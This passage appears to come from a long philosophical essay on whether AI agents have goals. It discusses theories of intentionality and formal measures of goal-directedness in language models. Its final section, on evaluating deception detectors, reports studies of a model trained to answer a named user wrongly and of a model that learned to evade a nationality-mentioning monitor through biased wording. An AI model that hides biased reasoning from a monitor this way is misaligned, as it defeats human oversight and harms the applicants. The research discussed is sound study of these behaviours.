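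The network gives each surrounding word a score s and weights that word's contribution in proportion to e^s. Suppose the agent is processing "charge", and the only surrounding words are "card", with a score of 2, and "the", with a score of 0. "Card" then gets a weight of about 0.88 and "the" about 0.12. The resulting numbers for "charge" would be different in a sentence about a phone battery. The network repeats this process through many layers, which allows it to track grammar as well as topic.

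The agent also responds to artefacts such as order numbers, receipts and photographs of cracked kettles. Like Slors in the fancy restaurant, it draws distinctions that make sense only within a culture, such as the one between a gift receipt and an ordinary receipt, which no dog draws. The agent meets this condition more easily than the others.

Its sensitivity can still fail in odd ways. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending business. The model managed the accounts badly and told customers that it would deliver goods in person, wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". It had learned how shopkeepers talk about deliveries, but it had no body to make them. The refund agent is better placed because its software can send the £40.

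### Friday comes and the money does not

The agent can correct people. If Priya says she has sixty days to return the kettle, it can point out that the policy allows thirty. In *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, Piwek (2024) thinks a speaker must assess what others say and also care how they assess what she says. In July 2024 he asked two chatbots to multiply large numbers and then challenged their answers. Gemini always conceded, even when the challenge was clearly wrong, while ChatGPT kept offering to recalculate. Neither seemed to him like a speaker who cared about its contribution.

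A newer model might defend a correct answer, but that alone would not show that it cared. Piwek also defines speaking as something a person does, which excludes the agent before anyone has tested it. Observing what the agent does when someone holds it to its promise is more informative.

On Saturday, Priya writes to say that she has not received the money. If the software starts every conversation afresh, the agent has no record of the promise and may even deny making it. If the shop keeps a log that the agent can read, the agent can find the promise, discover that the bank rejected the payment, explain this to Priya and send the money again. A good clerk would do much the same. The shop would pay the £40 in either case, so who pays can't be the difference between the agent and the clerk.

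In *Do LLMs Speak?*, Leighton distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. The agent responds to norms when it notices a mistake and corrects it. It would own them if it treated its claims as commitments for which others could hold it accountable, and Leighton thinks that current models don't do this. The clerk may be embarrassed or lose her job if she keeps breaking promises, but it is hard to say what the agent would lose.

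Not every participant needs ownership in this sense, because a two-year-old who says she will share her toys doesn't own the promise either. Someone who excludes the agent for lacking ownership has to explain why the toddler already counts as a participant. If the explanation is that she is on her way to owning her promises, then her status depends on her future. A dog that stops jumping on visitors after a scolding also responds to a norm without owning it.

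The agent's job doesn't settle whether it participates in the practice of giving refunds. Its message has consequences because the shop has authorised it to make refunds, much as a registrar's words can marry a couple because of the registrar's role. But a ticket machine that returns someone's coins also acts for a company, and few people would say that it participates in the practice.

Some philosophers say that a system like this speaks as a proxy for someone else. Sambrotta rejects this for typical chatbot conversations because nobody identifiable takes responsibility for what the chatbot says. The shop clearly could take responsibility in Priya's case, so the idea works better here. Another proposal is that users pretend a speaker produced the output, but Priya isn't pretending when she plans to spend the £40 on another kettle. Sambrotta instead calls such outputs "degenerate speech acts",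 which have the form of assertions although nobody undertakes the commitment. This also fits her case poorly if the shop stands behind the promise.

The agent has a fairly good claim to be a participant by the features that Slors emphasises, but a doubtful one by Brandom's stricter standard.

### Inference with and without commitment

Brandom explains content in terms of inference, and inference in terms of norms. Arai and Tsugawa argue that language models fit the part about inference. People infer "I can buy a twenty-dollar paperback" from "I have twenty dollars", although this isn't logically valid, since there may be no bookshop nearby. Such inferences were hard to capture in older AI programs, which relied on explicit logical rules. A language model learns them from how people use the words. The refund agent likewise goes from "it arrived cracked" to "she is owed a refund" without anyone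 writing out every premise.

In a well-known objection to theories of this kind, Fodor and Lepore argue that someone who infers that a brown cow is dangerous has learned something about cows, but "dangerous" is not part of what "brown" or "cow" means. Arai and Tsugawa reply that models learn "bachelors are unmarried" and "brown cows are dangerous" in the same way, without separating truths about meaning from truths about the world. They add that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine doubted whether anyone could separate the two cleanly.

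However, a model's failure to mark a distinction is weak evidence against the distinction. If the shop changes banks, the agent should stop believing that refunds take three days but keep believing that a refund returns the customer's money. It needs to treat the two beliefs differently, even if Quine is right that the boundary between these kinds of belief is blurred.

Arai and Tsugawa also propose that truth for language models is a matter of consensus, which human feedback helps to establish. This proposal faces the problem that Haugeland raised about the number of planets. Everyone who ranked the agent's answers might agree that the money will arrive by Friday and still be wrong, because the bank might take ten days.

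Their account is about language, and they deliberately stay neutral on whether models have mental content. It therefore doesn't show that the agent has goals or that it attributes beliefs to Priya. It also doesn't show whether a baby or a dog has thoughts, since neither produces sentences.

Sambrotta starts from the same theory but reaches the opposite verdict, because he gives priority to the norms. He says that a model's outputs conform to patterns of good inference without the model following any rule. Like the pupil who writes 2, 4, 6, 8, the model produces a series that fits a rule, but the series alone does not determine what would count as a mistake. He thinks the model has mastered a different kind of norm, about which words usually occur together.

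A clerk's past behaviour doesn't determine a rule any more than an AI agent's does. Brandom solves this problem by looking at how a community treats what people do, and customers and managers treat the agent's replies as correct or incorrect. To exclude the agent, Sambrotta must add that a participant has to be able to take on a commitment itself. He also says that nobody can infer understanding from output alone. But people credit one another with understanding based on what they say and do, and he doesn't explain what further evidence a child provides.

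Sambrotta's view has an awkward consequence for animals. He follows Brandom in calling them sentient, meaning conscious and flexibly responsive to their needs, but not sapient, meaning able to understand concepts. A dog waiting by the door for a walk has no more standing to make promises than the refund agent, so anyone who denies that the agent has goals because it lacks that standing must also deny that the dog has goals. Sambrotta can reply that the dog is conscious and the agent is not, but he would then be distinguishing them by consciousness rather than by social norms.

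### Words that already have a meaning

If an ant crawling across a beach traces the sentence "Nero played while Rome burned" by chance, it has not said anything about Nero. Grindrod asks whether the same is true of a language model's output. He thinks philosophers have usually answered by applying theories of how thoughts get their content, and that theories of how words get their meaning would be more useful. The meaning of words depends on a language that already exists, so someone can use them meaningfully without being the source of that meaning.

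He applies two such theories. Gareth Evans divided the users of a name into producers, who deal with the person or thing it names, and others, who pick the name up from them. Grindrod argues that on this theory a model can use names meaningfully, although it cannot be a producer. Ruth Millikan explains a word's meaning by the function that has led people to keep reproducing it. Grindrod argues that her theory also allows a model's words to have meaning, even if the model has no mental states.

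On this view, "refund" means refund in the agent's message, and the sentence is false if no money arrives. A toddler can likewise say "moon" and mean the moon before she knows much about it, because the adults around her already have the word. The view answers people who say that the agent's message is meaningless, but it does not show that the agent has promised anything, and Grindrod explicitly leaves such speech acts aside. Animals without a public language can't mean things in this way, but they may still have thoughts, which Grindrod's account doesn't try to explain.

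Leighton thinks that whether models speak depends on the framework one chooses. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed one of the most demanding frameworks. For the agent to mean that a refund is coming, it would have to intend Priya to believe it, to recognise that intention, and to believe it partly because she recognises the intention. Leighton accepts that models have no such intentions, but doubts that a two-year-old who points at a biscuit and says "want" has them either. Animal signals, as far as they count as language, would also fail Grice's test.

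Leighton therefore suggests starting from what the frameworks share, such as the role of language in coordinating action and correcting mistakes, and adding stricter requirements only when a question calls for them. To decide whether to buy another kettle, Priya only needs to know whether the shop's payments reliably follow the agent's messages. To decide whether to blame the agent, she also needs to know whether it owns its commitments.

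This is sensible advice about the word "speak", but it helps less with Slors's claim, which is about the ability to adopt the intentional stance. Changing the standard for speech doesn't change whether the agent has that ability. Leighton also takes it as widely agreed that language models have no mental states, which several philosophers now dispute.

### Whether the agent wants to refund Priya

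Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that some AI systems, called language agents, have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories. In these systems, software connects a model to a memory, a set of goals and ways of acting. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated village that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each villager had a file of observations and goals in ordinary English. The model picked out the relevant entries, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day, which it could revise as things happened. One villager, whose file included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, invited the others and used their suggestions in planning it.

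Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare such agents with several theories:

| What having a belief or desire requires | Their verdict on language agents |
| --- | --- |
| Tendencies to do what would satisfy one's desires if one's beliefs were true | They qualify |
| Behaviour that makes sense as that of a rational agent | They qualify |
| Internal states that have content and cause behaviour in the way folk psychology expects | They qualify |
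| Tendencies that include conscious experiences | Borderline, if they are not conscious |
| For desire, a tendency to feel pleasure | They fail, if they cannot be conscious |
| States that work as they do in human psychology | They may fail |

The refund agent would do about as well as the villager if its goals are equally stable. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less sure about a language model without the surrounding software, because its desires may not be stable enough.

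But the list leaves out the theories that matter most for Slors, such as Brandom's. Davidson is on the list as someone who explains belief by interpretation, but he also held that a believer must be able to interpret others, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't check whether language agents can. Their argument shows that the agent has goals on many theories that set no social condition, but it doesn't refute theories that do set one.

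They add a condition of their own to exclude puppets. A marionette can behave in very complicated ways, but each movement happens because the puppeteer has thoughts about it. They suggest that a system has beliefs and desires only if one can explain its behaviour without mentioning someone else's thoughts about that behaviour. This also excludes characters in novels, and companies such as Microsoft, which cannot sue anyone unless a lawyer thinks about suing on its behalf.

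The refund agent seems to pass this test. The managers wrote a policy about damaged goods, but none of them was thinking about Priya's kettle. If a supervisor had to approve each payment, her thoughts about that refund would partly explain it. Even then, the agent might have found the order, judged the claim and proposed the payment by itself, and we don't call a junior clerk a puppet just because her boss approves her work.

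Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini place animals, infants and machines on a single scale of behavioural complexity. They put earthworms near the bottom and doubt that anyone would gain much by crediting worms with beliefs. Amphibians, dogs and infants are at various points above them, and language agents are close to human adults. The ranking depends heavily on how much weight one gives to language, since a dog can cross a busy park to find its owner and the refund agent cannot. But on this scale, a creature can have goals without being human or taking part in any practice.

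List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, takes an approach inspired by Dennett's. For Dennett, the success of the intentional stance is what makes something an intentional system. But List treats that success only as evidence of agency, just as the success of theories of gravity is evidence that gravity exists.

The evidence for a goal is strongest when nothing else explains the behaviour well. If the rule "refund damaged goods within thirty days" predicts every payment, we have little reason to say the refund agent has goals. But if the payment system breaks down and the agent asks the finance department to make a transfer, the goal of getting Priya her money explains the request, while the rule does not.

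List also requires a goal to make a difference to what the system does. The agent would not make the payment without the goal, and would still make it in similar circumstances with the goal. He adds that explaining an action by a goal presupposes that the agent had other options. A system that meets all these conditions has free will in his sense, which can come in degrees.

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that keeping track of how things are may be a good way to predict text. Training that rewards only good predictions could therefore produce something like beliefs as a by-product. List uses this argument to answer the objection that a language model only produces statistically likely text. List also points out that a complete description of the algorithm would not rule out goals, just as a complete description of a person's neurons does not rule out that person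 having goals.

List's argument from gravity is less secure than it looks, because some of the best explanations rely on useful fictions. Engineers, for example, treat water as a continuous substance although it consists of molecules. List could reply that the continuous flow is real at its own level of description, but the same reply would help Dennett. The explanation by goals would then have to be compared with its rivals for each system, including an infant reaching for a toy or a dog looking for a hidden bone.

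Van Dijk stays closer to Dennett and also draws on Richard Rorty. On this view, people attribute understanding to one another because it helps them predict behaviour, and they can ask whether it would be equally useful with language models. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, and suggest the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people determine its objectives and limits. The term fits the refund agent well. However, a clerk's goal of processing refunds also comes from her employer, so the origin of that goal can't be the whole difference between her and the agent. She also has goals her employer never gave her, such as getting home by six.

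### Apologies and estimates

The agent told Priya that it was sorry. It might also have told her that the kettle probably broke in transit. Shevlin gives a reason to treat these statements differently. Some psychological concepts are "deep", meaning they apply only to states with the right underlying mechanism. Nausea is an example, because it involves particular bodily processes. Belief and desire are "shallow" by comparison, because people attribute them mainly based on stable patterns of behaviour. He thinks a language model is much more likely to have shallow states than deep ones. The agent may therefore believe that the kettle broke in transit but not feel sorry about it.

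Shevlin considers three ways of thinking about language models. The first treats them as mindless machines, often on the grounds that they only predict the next word. He replies that one can describe the same system at several levels. A scientist can explain how people sense temperature by describing what the sense is for, how it compares signals from warm and cold sensors, or which nerves are involved, and none of these explanations replaces the others. Similarly, predicting words could be part of an account of how a model holds beliefs.

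On the second view, models play roles, and users attribute mental states to them as they do to characters in a film. This explains why a chatbot may claim to have a body. But an actor who plays an angry man has real intentions, which explain what the character does. If nobody is behind the model's role, its consistent behavior needs another explanation. One suggestion is that the model stitches together fragments of human writing, much as players in a Surrealist game each add to a drawing after seeing only part of it. Shevlin finds this plausible for early models, which drifted between voices, but less plausible for assistants that keep the same character while they take in new information and use other software.

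He finds it more promising to treat models as minimal cognitive agents, with belief-like and desire-like states that can resemble human ones in some respects but not others. The refund agent can combine its beliefs about kettles with its beliefs about banks, which a chess computer cannot do. But it may lose a belief about Priya when the conversation ends, and it feels no distress at being wrong. Human beliefs also vary, since a religious conviction shapes someone's life and feelings in a way that a belief about where she left her glasses does not.

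This view handles infants and animals well, because they can score high where the agent scores low. A dog remembers for years who fed it, and it clearly matters to the dog if it is wrong about its food, but it can't draw conclusions about banks. Shevlin concedes that a realist who identifies beliefs with a specific human mechanism may still deny that language models have them. He also sets aside whether the models' states have genuine content, which Slors and Brandom think social practices provide.

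### Goals that need a living body

Some philosophers think that no amount of training or social life could give the agent goals, because it is the wrong kind of thing. In 1980 John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with an English rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in reply to those that come in. People outside think someone in the room understands Chinese, but the man doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, which he thought depends on the biological powers of the brain. According to Shevlin, he also made consciousness a condition of genuine intentionality. On his view, the refund agent does not want to repay Priya.

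The usual reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese. List similarly attributes free will to the AI system as a whole, not to the computer that runs it. Searle's response to the usual reply was that the man could memorise the rulebook and still not understand Chinese. He also pointed out that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. But a simulated calculator does calculate, so Searle needs a separate argument that wanting something is more like being wet than like calculating.

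Enactivists, who explain the mind by the activity of living bodies, have a different reason for excluding the agent. A bacterium swims towards sugar, and sugar counts as food only because the bacterium has to keep itself alive. Things can therefore go well or badly for it. The refund agent does nothing to keep itself running, since engineers supply its power and repair its servers. Nothing seems to go worse for it if Priya never gets her money.

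This is the best reason to doubt that the agent has goals of its own, because it explains why having nothing to lose might matter. But people also pursue goals that don't help them stay alive, and a hunger striker may die pursuing hers. Enactivists can answer that even her goal grew out of a life in which things mattered to her, but they would still have to show that every goal must begin that way.

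Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the idea that only conscious beings can have something at stake. They say that if we met an advanced alien species, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious. They also argue that if an agent has desires, satisfying them may make its life go better. To defend this, they imagine a being that behaves just like a person but has no experiences, and then give it a single constant experience of a blank white field. It is hard to see how adding this experience could make satisfying the being's desires good for it if it wasn't already. The example is a good objection to the view that a being needs some consciousness, no matter what kind, to have something at stake. But it won't persuade an enactivist, who denies that the agent has desires to satisfy.

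Searle and the enactivists both attribute intentionality to some nonhumans. Searle thought that babies and dogs have it, and enactivists find at least a basic form of it in bacteria. Searle also allowed that an artificial machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain. Neither view requires a creature to have learned from others. Octopuses would have goals on either view, although most live alone and grow up without parents, while the refund agent would have none despite its training on human speech.

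Hutto, a self-described radical enactivist, could use this to exclude the agent by saying that only living things can learn in the way ur-intentionality requires. If so, the agent would fail the first condition for participation because it is not alive, whatever part it plays in human practices.

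## Measurements of goals in AI systems

According to List, the evidence that the refund agent has a goal is strongest when no fixed rule explains its behaviour as well as a goal does. Over the past decade, AI researchers have written formulas for weighing such evidence. Many of these measure how well Dennett's intentional stance predicts what a system does. The formulas apply to both living things and machines, and none requires a system to take part in human practices.

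### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description lists how a system responds to each input, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". An agent description gives a goal and assumes that the system usually chooses the best action for reaching it. Newton's laws directly predict that a falling stone follows a parabola, which saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go, contains a network that picks strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would consist mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short.

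Bayes' rule turns this comparison into a probability. If both kinds of description start out equally likely, then

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the average probability that the agent descriptions gave to the behaviour, and D is the average for the device descriptions. In the most general version of the theory, simpler descriptions count for more. A description ℓ bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. This creates a difficulty, because a device description can include a program that works out the best move for any goal. Agent descriptions can then never be shorter by more than the length of that program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting how long a description takes to compute, which makes this trick more expensive.

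They tried a simpler version on a yellow triangle that moved around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle wanted to reach one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. The device descriptions predicted each move from the triangle's last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds that it was a device were more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds that it was an agent were about 940 to one. On another run it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, although 36 would have been enough. The odds that it was an agent were still nearly 100,000 to one, because the blue balloon was so hard to reach that even an inefficient route to it was good evidence of a goal.

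The result can depend heavily on which hypotheses the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. An observer who assumed that agents never change their goals would have calculated odds of about a trillion to one that the triangle was a device. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for changes of goal, the odds were about 700 trillion to one that it was an agent. They call the result a subjective probability because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

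### Changing the effects of an action

Someone who only watches a system can mistake luck for purpose. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly stops the water, but it isn't trying to. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that Orseau's method could classify such a rock as an agent, because the method considers only what a system actually does. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that learns its customers have become more sensitive to price will probably change its prices, but the rock will not adjust to a wider pipe.

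The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only three times in four. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips to the wrong side three times in four, choosing left gives it the 0.7 chance. A mouse that wants the cheese should then switch to left, while one that merely has a habit of going right will not. Failure to switch is evidence of a habit only if the mouse has had a chance to learn about the new ice, for example over repeated trials.

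A thermostat fails this test because, if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on when the room was cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reward. The finished program keeps doing what it learned when its environment changes, but training in the new environment would have produced a different program. This makes the idea of derived intentionality testable by experiment, since one can check whether a system adapts by itself or only because its makers would have changed it.

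Language models are harder to classify. The refund agent's weights stay the same while it works, but it can read that a command has changed. If its software reports that the refund command now sends gift vouchers, the agent may look for another way to return Priya's money, and would then pass the test without retraining. If it sends the voucher anyway, researchers would have to check that it had understood the message before concluding that it did not have the goal of returning her money.

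The result also depends on what the researcher includes in the model. If she records the mouse's position but leaves out the cheese, the method will identify a position as the mouse's goal. Even the number of agents can change. A common training method uses an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward they will bring. In a detailed model these are two agents. The actor's goal is to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic's goal is to predict accurately. In a coarser model, which is also accurate, there is one agent, and its goal is the reward.

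### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure is the amount by which a proposed goal improves on random guessing. They don't assume that the system is good at pursuing the goal. Instead, they consider every level of success it could have and, for each level, use the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes as little else as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, and so they call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a goal U and a system whose actual behaviour is π,

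MEG(U, π) = max over q of E[ Σ ( ln q(d | x) − ln(1/n) ) ].

Here d is the option the system takes, x is the information it has, and n is the number of options. The sum covers all its decisions, E is the average over what the system actually does, and q ranges over the predictions based on the goal. For a single decision, each of these predictions has the form

q(d | x) = e^(βu(d)) / Σ e^(βu(d′)),

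where u(d) is how well option d serves the goal on average, and the sum in the denominator covers all the options. The number β represents how reliably the system picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect pursuit.

Suppose the refund agent has two options, one that helps Priya get her money (u = 1) and one that doesn't (u = −1), and it takes the helpful one 90 per cent of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 3, or about 1.1, which gives the helpful option a probability of 0.9. The score is then

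0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + ln 2 ≈ −0.325 + 0.693 ≈ 0.37.

The unit is the nat, which measures information using natural logarithms.

| How often the system takes the goal-serving option | Score per choice, in nats |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% (a coin toss) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The score falls quickly as a system makes mistakes, but it rises again for a system that avoids the goal, because one can predict that system's choices just as well by assuming it works against the goal. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance.

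Scores add up over decisions, so ten choices like the agent's would give about 3.7 nats. That is roughly 40 to 1 in favour of the goal over random choice, which is why MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as an amount of evidence. The score doesn't depend on how strongly the researcher supposes the agent values the goal, because doubling u halves the best-fitting β. If the agent cannot affect the outcome, the score is zero.

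In one experiment, a program moved around a simulated grid where wind sometimes blew it towards a cliff, and researchers gradually enlarged its target from one square to four. As the target grew, the best possible behaviour scored lower, because doing well took less skill and so gave less evidence that the program was trying to reach the target. When a computer instead searched for whatever goal best predicted the program's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the program always went to the nearest target squares and so behaved as if its goal were to reach only those.

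### The choice of goals and options

The researcher has to decide how to divide up the options before calculating the score, and this can change it. Imagine that she splits the refund agent's unhelpful option into two, ignoring Priya and sending her to another department, and finds that the agent does each 5 per cent of the time. It still helps her 90 per cent of the time, but the calculation is now

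0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.05 + ln 3 ≈ 0.70.

The score has nearly doubled although the agent has done nothing differently. Part of the increase is harmless, because the maximum has also risen, from 0.69 to 1.10. But the score has also risen as a share of the maximum, from 53 to 64 per cent. Researchers therefore shouldn't compare their scores unless they have described the options in the same way.

Choosing which goals to test matters even more. Paying Priya quickly both satisfies her and ends the conversation. If the same option always serves both goals, both score 0.37, and more data of the same kind won't separate them. The researcher needs cases in which the goals conflict, such as a customer who would be better off if the agent took longer and checked her bank details. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system must score at least as high for some means as for the end they serve.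 If every route to the cheese goes through one square, the mouse will score at least as high for reaching the square as for reaching the cheese. Again, the researcher would have to move the cheese to tell the two goals apart.

Any system that always does the same thing in the same circumstances gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. This is the same problem that Dennett's lectern raises. MacDermott and colleagues therefore exclude a system's own actions from the list of possible goals, and they warn that scoring a language model on the text it produces would be of little use. The measurement would have to look at the effects of that text, such as whether the money reaches Priya.

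This seems to reintroduce social interpretation. Researchers get their candidate goals from human life, and they need to know what a refund is to test for "refunds Priya". Slors could say that the mathematics only refines an attribution that participants in human practices have already made. Orseau and colleagues wrote a program that inferred a goal from the triangle's movements, but people had given it the four balloons as candidate goals.

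This reply has some force as a point about the people who attribute goals, but much less as a point about the systems they attribute goals to. Once a researcher has chosen the options and goals, the behaviour determines the score, and anyone who repeats the calculation will get the same number. A computer search can also find a goal that nobody had in mind, as it did with the nearest target squares. Scientists in any field must choose what to measure. Doctors decided to record blood pressure because they cared about health, but a patient's blood pressure doesn't depend on what doctors care about.

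### Language models that stack blocks

These formulas are difficult to apply to language models. Calculating the MEG score requires running different behaviours in the system's environment, which may take too much computation for anything complicated. An agent can also score poorly because it lacks ability. For example, an agent that tries hard to repay Priya but keeps misreading account numbers may look indifferent to repaying her.

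Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, if a model is asked to build a tall tower, random choices would produce one of 15 centimetres, its abilities would allow 18, and it builds 17, then it scores 2/3. A less capable model can still score 1 if it builds the tallest tower it can.

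The models worked in a simulated world with three, four or five blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres tall. In one task, they had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. They could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10 per cent, which averaging 16 measurements would cut to 2.5 per cent. In other tasks, they had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build those towers despite interference from random errors and extracts from Wikipedia, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. The researchers tested each ability separately and used the results to simulate how well each model could have done on the whole task. They ran eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI 30 times on each task for each number of blocks.

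Most of the models did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and wrote that it should probably measure them again but would proceed "for now". It then built towers that were not the best possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was its only task, but no better than the others when it also had to decide what to build, so its goal-directedness score was lower.

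The models ranked in roughly the same order across the four tasks, and in a similar order in a different test, in which a tower of 15 blocks collapsed partway through and the model could either rebuild it or give up. This consistency suggests that the score reflects something about the model as well as the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when the researchers told it to "really go for it" and worse when they told it that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it was far from using its full ability.

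The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these kept inventing the environment's replies. The method is still useful, but its results can be interpreted in more than one way. A model that stops measuring early may be pursuing its goal weakly, or it may also be pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answer short, which its developers may have rewarded in training. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to the way people and animals balance a task against saving energy. Because they tested only the goal in the instructions, their results are good evidence of how far models pursue a goal they are given, but do not show whether the models have other goals.

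### Preferences between outcomes

One way to look for goals that nobody has specified is to ask a model what it prefers. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave language models many pairs of possible outcomes and made them choose one from each pair. They then fitted a model in which every outcome has an average value μ and some random variation σ. The probability of choosing x over y is

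P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ turns its argument into a probability using the bell curve. If x has a value of 1, y has a value of 0 and each σ is 0.5, the model should choose x about 92 per cent of the time.

The fitted values matched the models' choices more closely as models became more capable. Circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, became rare, and no consistent set of values can fit those. Some of the fitted values were disturbing, since certain models appeared to value people's lives differently depending on their nationality. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems emerge in language models as they grow.

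Consistent answers are evidence that a model ranks outcomes, but having a goal takes more than ranking them. A person can rank a hundred countries by how much they would like to live there and never try to move. A model might also rank outcomes consistently because it has learned which answers people usually give. Mazeika and colleagues reported that larger models' answers to open-ended questions increasingly agreed with the fitted values. This strengthens the evidence, but these answers were also text. A model would provide better evidence of a goal if it worked harder, or gave up something else, to bring about an outcome it had ranked highly.

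A model's answers may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. A model that always picks the first option will seem indifferent if researchers ask every question in both orders and average the results. A forced choice can make a tiny leaning look like a real preference, because the model has no way to say that the outcomes are equally good. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that the values models expressed in surveys were unstable across question formats.

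People have preferences even though their answers also change with wording, so the effect of wording doesn't show that models have none. It does mean that a measured preference is weak evidence until it has held across several changes of format, and that researchers should report how much it changed.

Ward (2025), in *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, treats this kind of stability as part of agency. He holds that a system has agency to the extent that it adapts robustly, in a range of general environments, to achieve coherent goals. He considers this essentially equivalent to Dennett's criterion that it is useful to describe the system in terms of beliefs and goals. A chess program adapts well only within chess, while a language model can deal with almost any subject but may change its behaviour in response to irrelevant features of a prompt. Ward thinks that training by reward probably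 makes models' behaviour more coherent, though he warns that a model may not adopt the reward as its goal. He finds the evidence about current systems inconclusive.

### Goals, roles and instructions

The refund agent might tell a customer, falsely, that the shop doesn't give refunds. The shop may have instructed it to say this. A trainer may have asked it to play a dishonest clerk so that new staff could practise handling complaints. Or its training may have rewarded it for saving the shop money. The message could be the same in each case, so reading it more closely won't reveal which explanation is right.

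Testing a method of detecting deception requires clear examples of an AI system trying to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers don't yet have enough such examples, since labelling one requires knowing what the system believes and wants. They add that, in the worst case, there may be no definite answer about what current language models believe and want.

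One classification of deception comes from research on animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. An opossum plays dead by instinct, but only when threatened. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, that suggests a learned response and not a plan to mislead. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, chooses her bet because of what she expects her opponent to think.

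Language models also produce behaviour that fits more than one of these descriptions. In one study, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice. The model had probably just learned to respond that way to the name, and did not want Alice to believe anything. In another, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may only have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say the question needs investigation.

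Role-play makes such cases more common. Assistants usually behave honestly, so researchers who want to study deception often put them in a fictional scenario that encourages it. Smith and colleagues doubt whether a model that deceives someone in such a scenario intends to deceive, because it may be treating the scenario as an instruction to play a part. A prompt can also change what the model seems to believe, so a statement may be honest even if it contradicts the model's answer in another conversation.

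Even when a goal explains the behaviour, it may be unclear whose goal it is. A network can run thousands of conversations at once, and its developers have usually trained it to present one character, or persona, in most of them. Suppose the agent tries to save the shop money. If it stops when someone removes a line from its instructions, the goal belonged to that conversation. If it tries to save money whenever it plays the shop's assistant but not when it plays a consumer lawyer, one could say the goal belongs to the persona. If it still steers customers away from refunds when it plays the lawyer, that is evidence of a goal in the underlying model. These cases differ in how far the goal persists, which experimenters can measure by changing one thing at a time.

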